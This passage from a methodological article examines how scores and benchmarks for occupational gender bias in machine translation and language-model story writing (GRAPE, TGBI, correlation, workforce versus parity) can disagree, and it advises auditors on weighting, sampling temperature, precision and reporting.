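B has no agreed meaning for a system that chooses at random. One extension defines the error as the distance between the system's feminine share and women's share of the workforce. The workforce sampler then has no error, so its B is −1 for every occupation. Another extension defines the error as the chance that the pronoun is wrong for a randomly chosen worker. The sampler's error for nurses would then be 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 10% for the majority system, and the sampler's mean B over the four occupations would be 0.5.

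The two definitions agree for deterministic systems, so Farkas and Németh didn't have to choose between them. But a system that picks genders at random in workforce proportions beats one that always picks the majority gender under the first definition, and loses to it under the second. An auditor of a chat model would have to decide whether the aim is to represent the workforce, as in the first definition, or to guess individual workers' genders correctly, as in the second.

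### GRAPE and relative differences

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues introduced a score that works for random and deterministic systems alike. GRAPE, short for Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs, is

GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

where *p* is a gender's share of the gendered translations and *p_ref* is its share in the reference distribution. The auditor calculates it separately for feminine and masculine forms. A score of 0 means that the system matches the reference, and a score of 1 means that it uses the form twice as often as expected. With the workforce as the reference, three of the example systems have these scores:

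| System and form | Nurse | Teacher | Doctor | Builder | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine: feminine | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always masculine: masculine | 9 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 2.84 |
| Majority gender: feminine | 0.11 | 0.67 | −1 | −1 | −0.31 |
| Majority gender: masculine | −1 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Coin flip: feminine | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.11 | 9 | 2.13 |
| Coin flip: masculine | 4 | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.47 | 0.92 |

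The lowest possible score is −1, for a form that the system never uses. The highest is 1/p_ref − 1, so it depends on the occupation. Masculine forms can score as high as 9 for nurses but only 0.05 for builders, because 95% of builders are men.

The feminine and masculine scores have opposite signs, but they are the same size only when the reference is parity. For nurses, the coin-flip system produces 40 percentage points too few feminine forms and 40 too many masculine ones. Dividing by women's 90% share gives a feminine score of −0.44, while dividing by men's 10% share gives a masculine score of 4. The same translations therefore look nine times as far from the benchmark if an auditor reports only the masculine score instead of only the feminine one.

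The means are even harder to interpret. The coin-flip system has positive means for both genders, as if it used too many feminine forms and too many masculine ones. This is impossible because the two shares always add up to 100%. The majority system appears to use too few of both. These results come from averaging ratios with different denominators, so an auditor shouldn't use a mean GRAPE to decide which gender a system favours.

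Small reference shares can also change which occupations look worst. In Murillo and colleagues' Spanish translations, housekeepers had the highest masculine score, at 23.4, compared with 12.4 for tailors and 7.7 for receptionists. In their Basque figures, men are 3.5% of housekeepers, 7.3% of tailors and 10.7% of receptionists. Calculating back from the scores shows that the systems used masculine forms for about 85% of housekeepers, 98% of tailors and 93% of receptionists. Housekeepers had the lowest masculine share of the three but by far the highest score. The masculine share exceeded the share of men by about 82 percentage points for both housekeepers and receptionists, and by about 90 for tailors.

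The upper limit helps find mistakes. Men are 13.2% of cashiers in the same figures, so the masculine score can't exceed 6.6, but the paper gives 6.9 for Spanish. Either the score or the workforce share must be wrong. Translation errors can also produce high scores. The highest feminine score for any system, 3.09, was for the Basque word for a police officer, which the system often translated as the name of the police force, a feminine noun.

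The feminine score cannot rise far in a job done mostly by women. If 80% of nurses were women, a system that translated every nurse as feminine would score only 0.25. Murillo and colleagues also conclude that feminine over-representation of nurses was very weak, because the score was only 0.18 in Spanish, but with the same 80% share, that score would mean that 94% of the translations were feminine.

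### Correlation with the workforce

An auditor can also calculate the Pearson correlation between the feminine share of each occupation's translations and women's share of its workers. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two shares rise together in roughly a straight line. The correlation is 1 for the workforce sampler and 0.82 for the majority system.

Correlation doesn't measure how often a system uses feminine forms overall. A sixth system might use them a tenth as often as the workforce figures suggest, for 9% of nurses, 6% of teachers, 4.5% of doctors and 0.5% of builders. Only 5% of its translations would be feminine, but its correlation would also be 1. This is how the systems Murillo and colleagues tested could correlate moderately with Basque labour figures even though they all favoured masculine forms.

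A system can also get a fairly high correlation from a single stereotype. If it made every nurse feminine and everyone else masculine, its correlation would be 0.75. The correlation is undefined for the always-masculine and coin-flip systems, because their feminine shares don't vary and the formula would divide by zero. In a real audit, the coin-flip system's shares would vary a little by chance, which would produce a meaningless correlation.

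Fitting a straight line to the same data solves part of this problem:

feminine share = intercept + slope × women's share of workers

The workforce sampler has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The sixth system has a slope of only 0.1 because it rarely uses feminine forms. The majority system has a slope of 1.33, so its translations are more segregated than the workforce. Always using the masculine and flipping a coin both give a slope of 0, but their intercepts are 0% and 50%. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), which examines the gender of characters in stories written by language models, reports slopes and intercepts for a similar reason, although its lines don't use labour figures.

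### The five systems compared

The table also gives the average distance from the workforce figures, in percentage points, and the translation gender bias index (TGBI) from Cho and colleagues. The GRAPE column covers feminine forms over the whole test set. The GRAPE score is the same whether the reference is the workforce or parity, because women's average share of the four jobs is 50%.

| System | Mean distance from workforce | Mean B | GRAPE, whole set | Correlation | TGBI, whole set | TGBI, by occupation |
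|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50 points | 2.125 | −1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Majority gender | 25 points | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workforce sampling | 0 points | – | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Coin flip | 25 points | – | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always neutral | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

No system comes first on every score. The majority system has the best possible B for a deterministic system, and the workforce sampler has the best distance and correlation. The coin-flip system has the highest TGBI by occupation of the four gendered systems, but it is as far from the workforce as the majority system is. Only the system that always uses the masculine does badly on every score.

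The neutral system has the highest TGBI but no other score. To calculate B, an auditor would have to decide which workers "they" leaves out. The auditor could choose nobody, since "they" can refer to anyone, or everybody, since it doesn't specify that the worker is a woman or a man. GRAPE is undefined because there are no gendered translations to take a share of. If the auditor included neutral translations in the total, the feminine and masculine shares would both be zero and both scores would be −1, which would misleadingly indicate severe bias against both women and men.

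A single gendered translation can produce a misleading score. A system that left gender open in 99 of 100 sentences and used the masculine in the other would have the same GRAPE as one that used the masculine every time.

### Pooling and weighting

The majority system's TGBI falls from 0.5 to 0 when the auditor averages separate scores for each occupation instead of pooling the occupations, because pooling hides the gender segregation between them.

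B also depends on the order of the steps. The always-masculine system's mean B over the four occupations is 2.125. Its total error is 200 points and the smallest possible total is 100, so calculating B from the totals gives 1. The first result is the average relative error per occupation, and the second is the relative error over all the translations. Either is defensible, but readers can't tell which one a report uses if it gives only "B".

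Farkas and Németh had to combine scores even within single categories of the labour figures. For "Dancers and Choreographers", they averaged the dancer's score of 0 and the choreographer's 0.4 to get 0.2. If they had pooled the two translations instead, half the pronouns would have been feminine. That is eight percentage points below women's 58% share, and closer to it than any single pronoun could be.

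The score also depends on how much each occupation counts. Suppose that, of all the workers in the four jobs, 10% are nurses, 30% are teachers, 10% are doctors and 50% are builders. Weighting the occupations by their number of workers reduces the always-masculine system's mean B from 2.125 to 0.95, because the high score for nurses now counts for less. It also reduces women's overall share from 50% to 34%. The majority system's translations stay the same, but feminine forms would make up 40% of its weighted total, about 18% higher than women's share, so it would no longer have parity.

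To compare sectors such as healthcare and education, Farkas and Németh weighted occupations by number of workers. They also separated jobs done mostly by women from those done mostly by men. Otherwise, a sector with many female-dominated jobs would look worse simply because Google Translate used "he" so often. Cho and colleagues preferred to weight their sets of sentences equally, so that the small sets would still count.

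Weighting occupations equally is better for measuring how a system treats the typical job title, while weighting them by number of workers is better for estimating how many people the system's choices could affect. Neither method reflects what readers see, which depends on how often each occupation appears in the texts people translate. An auditor working for a hospital or a newspaper could count the job titles in the organization's documents and use those counts as weights.

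### Repeated outputs and temperature

Translating the same sentence repeatedly can show how strongly a chat model favours one gender, but it adds nothing for a deterministic system.

The result depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures make likely words more likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software always chooses the most probable word. If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, it will use "he" in about 69% of translations at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Two audits at different temperatures could therefore find the same model fairly balanced or almost completely masculine.

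Other research on language models suggests that the effect is often smaller than this calculation implies. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with women or men, found that temperature had a limited effect on most of its models, though it notes that a low temperature can widen the gap between two nearly equal options. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, one model wrote about a female main character in 78.6% of its stories at a temperature of 1 and in 81.7% when it always chose the most probable word. Always choosing the most probable word is deterministic, so the remaining variation in gender must come from differences between the prompts. Varied test sentences could similarly produce a mix of genders in a translation audit.

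The effect of temperature on the masculine default in translation is still unclear. Rescigno and colleagues used a low temperature and left higher ones to future research. Murillo and colleagues ran DeepSeek with its default settings instead of a temperature of 0, so the settings could explain some of the differences between their systems.

Other settings can remove the less likely gender altogether. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 because always choosing the most probable answer would hide variation in the models' preferences. But it also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most probable words whose combined probability reaches 90%. If "he" had a probability of 92%, the software would discard "she" and use "he" every time.

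Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations of each sentence, and a similar cut-off may have affected them. For a sentence that referred to a mechanic as "they", OPUS-MT, an open translation model, used only masculine nouns in Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian. But the sampling method removed words with a probability below 20%, so a feminine article with a probability of 15% would never have appeared. The samples show a strong masculine default, but they can't show that the model gave feminine forms zero probability.

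After Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied a method meant to reduce bias, every Ukrainian translation used a feminine word for the mechanic. Bias increased on their measure because the translations now varied less, though an auditor who only wanted more feminine forms would see the change as progress.

Some studies draw several answers to each question and keep the most common one. *DIF* (2025), a test of bias in multiple-choice answers, did this with three answers and found that changing the temperature added noise without a clear pattern. An auditor measuring shares, though, should keep every answer. If a model uses "he" 60% of the time, "he" will be the most common of three answers about 65% of the time, so keeping only the most common answer makes the output more one-sided.

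### How precise the scores are

With 22 independent translations for an occupation and an observed feminine share of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 21 percentage points either way. With 128, it is about nine points. Both figures assume that the translations are independent. Drawing 128 translations of one sentence gives a precise estimate for that sentence but doesn't show whether a different wording would change the result. An auditor limited to 128 translations per occupation will usually learn more by drawing several from each of many texts.

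GRAPE makes these uncertainties larger when the reference share is small. In the example, women are 5% of builders, so with 22 translations the feminine GRAPE is −1 if none are feminine, −0.09 if one is and 0.82 if two are. One more feminine translation can therefore change the result from too few feminine forms to far too many. For doctors, one translation changes the score by only 0.1.

Correlations are also imprecise when there are few occupations. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared how strongly each system's output correlated with labour figures and with stereotype ratings across 59 occupational groups. With that many groups, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.67. With only four occupations, as in the example, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

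When two systems translate the same sentences, the auditor can compare them more precisely by pairing the results. One method is to swap the two systems' results at random for some sentences, recalculate the difference between their scores, and repeat thousands of times. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain the real difference. Murillo and colleagues used 10,000 such swaps to test a related question, whether masculine and feminine versions of a sentence get translations of different quality.

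The benchmark also has a margin of error. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues took their labour figures from the European Union Labour Force Survey, which covers a sample of the population. If women were 92% of nurses instead of 90%, the always-masculine system's B for nurses would rise from 8 to 10.5. A deterministic system translates a fixed set of sentences the same way every time, so repeating the translations would not expose this uncertainty. The auditor has to recalculate the score with slightly higher and lower workforce shares.

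## What happens when one system is measured against several benchmarks

The same translations can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Farkas and Németh compared one batch of Google translations with two countries' workforce figures and with perception ratings. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared six systems with parity, labour figures and older ratings. Murillo and colleagues compared 15 systems with labour figures only, but their scores also show how far some of the translations are from parity.

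### One batch of translations, five error rates

The Google translations date from April 2020, so the results are out of date, but they make a good example because only the benchmark changes. A pronoun counts as wrong against the workforce figures if most people in the job have the other gender, and against the ratings if survey respondents associated the job with the other gender.

| Benchmark | Occupations | Wrong pronouns | Wrong if every pronoun were "he" |
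|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | Full list | 35% | about 40% |
| US workforce | Full list | 44% | about 43% |
| Hungarian workforce | 100 in the survey | 30% | – |
| Perception ratings | 100 in the survey | 20% | 34% |
| Gender-neutral translation | Full list | 100% | 100% |

All the translations fail the gender-neutral benchmark because each one contains "he" or "she".

The last column is calculated from other figures in the paper. Against the Hungarian workforce, 77% of the errors were "he" for a job done mostly by women, and these errors affected 27% of all the occupations. Google Translate got 67% of the female-dominated occupations wrong, so those occupations must make up about 40% of the list (27 ÷ 67). A program that always wrote "he" would get all of them and no others wrong, for an error rate of about 40%.

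Google Translate therefore did about as badly by the US figures as a program that ignored the job title. It used "she" for 27% of the female-dominated occupations but also for 22% of the male-dominated ones, so the gains in the first group and the losses in the second roughly cancelled out.

The gap between 35% and 44% is hard to interpret because the two lists contain different jobs. Service, sales, office and healthcare occupations make up 39% of the US categories but 27% of the Hungarian ones. Female-dominated occupations, however, are only slightly more common in the US list (43%) than in the Hungarian one (40%). If Google Translate's error rates for female- and male-dominated jobs had stayed the same, this difference would have raised the overall rate from 35% to about 37%. The other seven points could come from the particular jobs in each list, imperfect matches between the categories,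 or real differences between the two workforces. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to rescore only the occupations that have figures for both countries.

Google Translate was wrong more often by the US figures, but its typical error was larger by the Hungarian ones. Among the occupations with a wrong pronoun, the median bias score was 1.01 by the Hungarian figures and 0.85 by the US ones.

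For the 100 surveyed occupations, the same pronouns included 30 errors when compared with the workforce figures and 20 when compared with the public's ratings. At least ten pronouns therefore didn't match the gender of most workers in the job but did match the public's view of it. Farkas and Németh conclude that the translations are closer to public perceptions than to workforce statistics.

Google Translate's closer agreement with the ratings than with the workforce figures may reveal little about what the system had learned. The survey was meant to include equal numbers of male- and female-dominated occupations, but respondents rated only 34 of the 100 as feminine. Any system that favours "he" will agree more with a benchmark that contains fewer feminine jobs. If the list was balanced, a system that always wrote "he" would make about 50 errors by the workforce figures and 34 by the ratings,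 a wider gap than Google Translate's.

### Why totals agree when occupations don't

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report GRAPE scores, which measure the excess of a gendered form relative to its share in the benchmark. Google Translate's masculine score changes little with the benchmark in French, from 0.92 against parity to 0.89 against labour figures, but falls from 0.97 to 0.72 in Greek.

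The difference comes from the labour figures. In French, a score of 0.92 against parity means that 96% of the gendered forms were masculine (0.5 × 1.92). The same translations score 0.89 against the French labour figures, so men's share in those figures must be about 51% (0.96 ÷ 1.89). In Greek, 98.5% of the forms were masculine, and men's share is about 57% (0.985 ÷ 1.72). So when the auditor pools all the occupations, the French labour benchmark is almost the same as parity, while the Greek one is about seven points above it.

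The labour scores make Google Translate look better in Greek than in French, even though it used more masculine forms in Greek. This is partly because the scores have different upper limits. A system that always used the masculine would score about 0.97 against the French figures but only about 0.75 against the Greek ones, so Google Translate's Greek score of 0.72 is close to the worst possible. The feminine scores of −0.92 in French and −0.97 in Greek show the difference more clearly. They mean Google Translate produced 8% of the expected feminine forms in French and 3% in Greek.

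A pooled share of 51% can also hide occupations whose own shares are far from half. More than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, but most of the systems used the masculine for them in over 80% of the French translations. Those systems' masculine score for secretaries is therefore above 0.6 against parity and above 7 against the labour figures. A hypothetical occupation that is 90% men, with 96% of its translations masculine, would score 0.92 against parity but only 0.07 against the labour figures. A total that includes both occupations can be about the same on either benchmark.

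The Basque results show how much the benchmark affects which occupations look worst. These are four female-dominated jobs from the Spanish translations, averaged over the systems. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores:

| Occupation | Women in the Basque figures | Masculine score against labour figures | Masculine share of translations | Masculine score against parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
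| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 0.71 |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 0.96 |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 0.90 |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score against the labour figures but the lowest against parity. An auditor who wanted to fix the worst occupation would start with housekeepers under one benchmark and tailors under the other. (For tailors, part of the problem may be the lack of an established feminine form of *sastre*.)

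Nurses are the opposite case. If 80% of Basque nurses are women, their feminine score rises from a low 0.18 against the labour figures to about 0.89 against parity. Nurses would then be almost as one-sided as hairdressers, but in the other direction.

Averages over groups of occupations can mislead too. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used ratings from 1975 to sort occupations into stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine groups. Converted from their parity scores, the masculine shares are:

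| System | Masculine jobs, French | Neutral jobs, French | Feminine jobs, French | Feminine jobs, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98% | 98% | 55% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 93% | 39% | 48% |
| EuroLLM | 98% | 94% | 46% | 39% |
| M2M100 | 98% | 99% | 71% | 67% |
| NLLB, smaller version | 98% | 97% | 54% | 57% |
| NLLB, larger version | 90% | 84% | 41% | 57% |

(NLLB is an open translation model from Meta, and EuroLLM is a language model for European languages.)

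The systems treated neutral jobs almost the same as masculine ones, which fits a masculine default that only a strong feminine stereotype can override. The feminine group looks the fairest when parity is the benchmark, since most of its figures are fairly near 50%. But the systems translated "nurse" mostly as feminine and, in French, "secretary" mostly as masculine, and an average over jobs like these can be near 50% even if none of them is balanced. If the benchmark is people's ratings of the jobs, 55% masculine is far too high for jobs rated as strongly feminine.

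### Rankings of systems

Within one language, switching between parity and labour figures couldn't change the order of the six systems by overall masculine score, because every system had a higher share of masculine forms than either benchmark. Dividing by 51% instead of 50% changes all the scores but not their order. The larger NLLB model therefore does best on both benchmarks, with 83% masculine forms in French and 79% in Greek.

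The order does change if the auditor uses correlation, which measures whether a system uses more feminine forms for jobs with more women. In French, the larger NLLB model's correlation with the labour figures is 0.41, compared with 0.65 for EuroLLM and 0.63 for Claude, both of which used the masculine about 93% of the time. In Greek, NLLB's 0.21 is the lowest of the six. It used more feminine forms than the others, but their distribution across jobs matched the labour figures less closely.

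EuroLLM also has the highest correlation with the 1975 ratings (0.70 in French and 0.74 in Greek). An auditor who wants translations to resemble the workforce could rank it first, while one who wants them to avoid stereotypes could rank it last. Both would be relying on much the same pattern, because mostly the same jobs are feminine in the ratings and in the workforce figures.

The benchmarks conflict in a similar way in the Basque audit. Correlations with the labour figures ranged from 0.066 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 0.487 for GPT-5 in Spanish. At 0.487, a straight line based on the labour figures would account for about 24% of the variation between occupations in the translations. GPT-5 matched the figures most closely of the 15 systems, yet like the rest it favoured masculine forms. In French, NLLB was slightly ahead of it (0.430 compared with 0.424), but that difference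 is far too small to rank the two systems on a list of 78 occupations.

In Murillo and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, additional training on Basque raised the correlation with the workforce from 0.215 to 0.409 for the large version and from 0.066 to 0.270 for the small one, but the models still had a masculine default. Murillo and colleagues also suggest that training for translation improves the correlation, which is less convincing. They count GPT-5 among the systems with such training, although it is a general-purpose model, and two dedicated Basque translation services, Itzuli and Elia, scored only 0.284 and 0.246 in Spanish.

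### Findings that don't depend on the benchmark

The most robust finding is that systems default to the masculine. In the Hungarian audit, the pronoun should have been "she" in 77% of the errors when measured against Hungarian workforce figures, 71% against US figures and 85% against perception ratings. All six systems in the French and Greek audit used too many masculine forms, whether measured against parity or labour figures. They also did badly on gender-neutral translation because they rarely left the gender ambiguous.

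Newer evidence from Portuguese supports this. Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, tested Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 120 English sentences from WinoMT. Each sentence mentions two people and gives the gender of only one. The translations used mostly masculine forms, both for people whose gender was stated and for those whose gender wasn't, and the two translation services were more biased than the two chat models. When the source states a person's gender, translating it as a different one is an error whichever reference distribution is used. The sample is small, though, and Xu and Mendes describe the comparison as preliminary.

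Systems also seem to follow stereotypes slightly more closely than they follow the makeup of the workforce. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found a higher correlation with the stereotype ratings than with the labour figures in 11 of 12 comparisons, and a tie in the other. Correlation doesn't depend on a system's overall masculine share, so the masculine default can't explain this as easily as it explains the Hungarian result. But the differences are small (0.13 at most), and the 11 comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same 59 groups of occupations and several systems make similar choices.

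The choice between two benchmarks changes the direction of the measured bias only when a system's output falls between them. If a system uses feminine forms for 2% of aerospace engineers in the US, it uses too few by both the workforce figure of 7.8% and parity. If it uses them for 20%, it uses too many by the workforce figure and too few by parity. Most current results fall below both benchmarks, so auditors who disagree about which to use can often still agree that a system is too masculine. They will disagree more as systems improve and more results fall between the benchmarks.

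### How reducing one deviation can enlarge another

The same example shows why a developer can't always satisfy two benchmarks. Raising the feminine share for aerospace engineers from 2% to 7.8% brings it closer to both the workforce share and parity. Raising it further, up to 50%, brings it closer to parity but takes it further from the workforce share. For housekeepers, who are almost all women, raising the feminine share from 15% to 50% improves the result on both benchmarks, but going beyond 50% improves only the match with the workforce.

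Developers who raise the feminine share for every job at once can also replace one deviation with another. This seems to have happened with language models when they write stories in English. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to begin 75 stories each for every one of 106 occupations, and identified the main character's gender from the name. Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of the main characters. The male share was 14 to 29 percentage points below the US labour figures on average, and 19 to 35 points below a benchmark based on perception ratings.

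The stereotypes remained in all ten models. Their ranking of occupations from most masculine to most feminine matched the ratings more closely than it matched the labour figures. This may be partly due to the data, because several rated jobs, such as "writer" and "author", shared a single labour figure, which can't reflect any difference between them.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, traced the change through the training of one model, OLMo 3. They had the original model and the versions after each of three later training stages write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the original model after the first of these stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. By the end, women's share of the characters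 exceeded their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the original model's stereotypes persisted.

An invented example shows what multiplying the odds by 3.14 does:

| Occupation | Female share before | Female share after | Distance from parity before | Distance from parity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 14% | 45 points | 36 points |
| Author | 50% | 76% | 0 points | 26 points |
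| Nurse | 80% | 93% | 30 points | 43 points |
| Average | 45% | 61% | 25 points | 35 points |

Carpenters move closer to parity, while authors and nurses move further from it. If the original shares had matched the workforce, all three would now exceed the workforce figures. The gap between carpenters and nurses grows only slightly, from 75 points to 79. An auditor could call the training a success by reporting only the result for carpenters, or an overcorrection by reporting only the average.

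The cause of the shift is unclear. Chen and colleagues suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful and harmless, and note that GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways. The OLMo comparison is better evidence because it follows one model through its training stages. It still doesn't explain the shift, since feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones in the first-stage training data, which mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

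These results are for stories, and translation can give the opposite result. GPT-4o favoured women in the story experiment and masculine forms in the Portuguese audit. A story needs a name for its main character, while a Portuguese translation needs a grammatical form, and the masculine is the conventional choice. An auditor therefore can't use a chat model's stories to infer how it translates, and a developer who corrects the stories may leave the translations as masculine as before.

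### Matching the benchmark to the question

An auditor should start with the question that the audit has to answer. These are the usual questions, each with a benchmark that fits it and a rival that would expose what the main one misses:

| Question | Main benchmark | Rival to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system exaggerate the imbalance in each job? | Occupational statistics | Parity within each occupation |
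| Does it represent women and men equally? | Parity, within each occupation and overall | Occupational statistics |
| Does it add information that the source lacks? | Gender-neutral translation | Parity among the gendered translations |
| Does it cost some users more? | Equal effort to correct feminine and masculine versions | Gender-neutral translation |

Answering the question about exaggeration requires a suitable score as well as a suitable benchmark. Farkas and Németh set out to measure amplification, but none of the pronouns they count as wrong is an example of it, because each one goes against the majority of workers. Amplification occurs among the pronouns they count as right, because using "she" every time for a job that is 60% women makes the job look entirely female. To find it, an auditor has to compare the shares of pronouns and workers, and separate the occupations where the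 system exaggerates the workforce's imbalance from those where it goes the other way. French secretaries would be in the second group, though the result is still unfair to the women who do the job.

An auditor concerned with equal representation should choose either overall parity or parity within each occupation as the main test but report both, since overall parity can hide occupations that are translated mostly as one gender. If the concern is that translations add gender information missing from the source, a rival benchmark is useful alongside the neutral one, because the neutral benchmark can't distinguish a masculine default from an even split between masculine and feminine.

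A count of masculine and feminine forms is only a rough guide to the editing work users have to do, which *What the Harm?* measured. An auditor with a small budget could give a few dozen translations to several editors, ask them to make some feminine and others masculine, and compare how long the edits take. If the system's users include people who are neither women nor men, some edits should produce neutral versions.

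The table omits perception ratings because a close match to them could be good or bad. If an auditor uses the ratings to detect stereotypes, occupational statistics are the obvious alternative explanation for a close match, because a system could match the ratings simply by matching the gender shares in the workforce.

### How a favourable benchmark can make a system look fair

If Google's developers had seen all the Hungarian results before choosing a benchmark, they could have truthfully announced that the translations agreed with public perceptions for 80% of occupations. But a program that always wrote "he" would have agreed with those perceptions for 66%, and Google's translations agreed with the US workforce for only 56% of a different list of jobs.

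The newer audits also allow developers to report flattering results selectively. OpenAI could advertise that GPT-5 has the highest correlation with the Basque workforce when translating into Spanish, and omit that the model favours masculine forms. Google could report its labour score for Greek instead of French. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues call presenting a biased model as fair "fairwashing", and they kept their method and score simple partly to avoid contributing to it. A simple score makes the calculation easier to check, but developers can still choose the most flattering benchmark.

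Auditors can prevent much of this by writing down the question, the main and rival benchmarks, and the rule for calling a result biased before they translate anything. The plan should include the country and year of any labour figures, since those choices can also change the verdict. If the results reveal a problem, such as a labour category that combines two very different jobs, auditors can change the plan but should publish the original result next to the new one.

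It also helps to report what an always-masculine system would score, which can be calculated without new translations. In the 2020 audit, this would have shown that an error rate of 44% was no better than a system would get by ignoring the job title. In the Greek audit, it would have shown that Google Translate's 0.72 was close to the worst possible score of about 0.75.

### What to report

The description of the data behind the benchmark should be specific enough for someone else to find the same figures. "French labour statistics" is too vague, but the survey's name and the years it covers would be enough.

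The level matters because a verdict may hold for a broad group of jobs but not for every job within it. The finding about French secretaries, for example, covers a broad group, so it doesn't show that every kind of secretary in the group had mostly masculine translations.

Exclusions can remove much of a test set without readers noticing. The 1975 ratings covered only 97 of the 436 detailed occupations after the team matched job titles and dropped occupations with inconsistent ratings. The table of stereotype groups also omits jobs rated between 2.5 and 3 or between 5 and 5.5 on the seven-point scale. The auditor should report how many occupations each result is based on, and how many neutral and undetermined translations each score leaves out.

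A short statement of this kind for Google Translate's Greek results could read: "Of the gendered forms, 98.5% were masculine. This is 48.5 percentage points above parity and about 41 points above men's share in the Greek labour figures for 2011 to 2023. A system that always used the masculine would be 50 points above parity and 43 points above men's share. These figures exclude neutral translations." The full report would add a table with the feminine share for each occupation, so that readers can apply other benchmarks.
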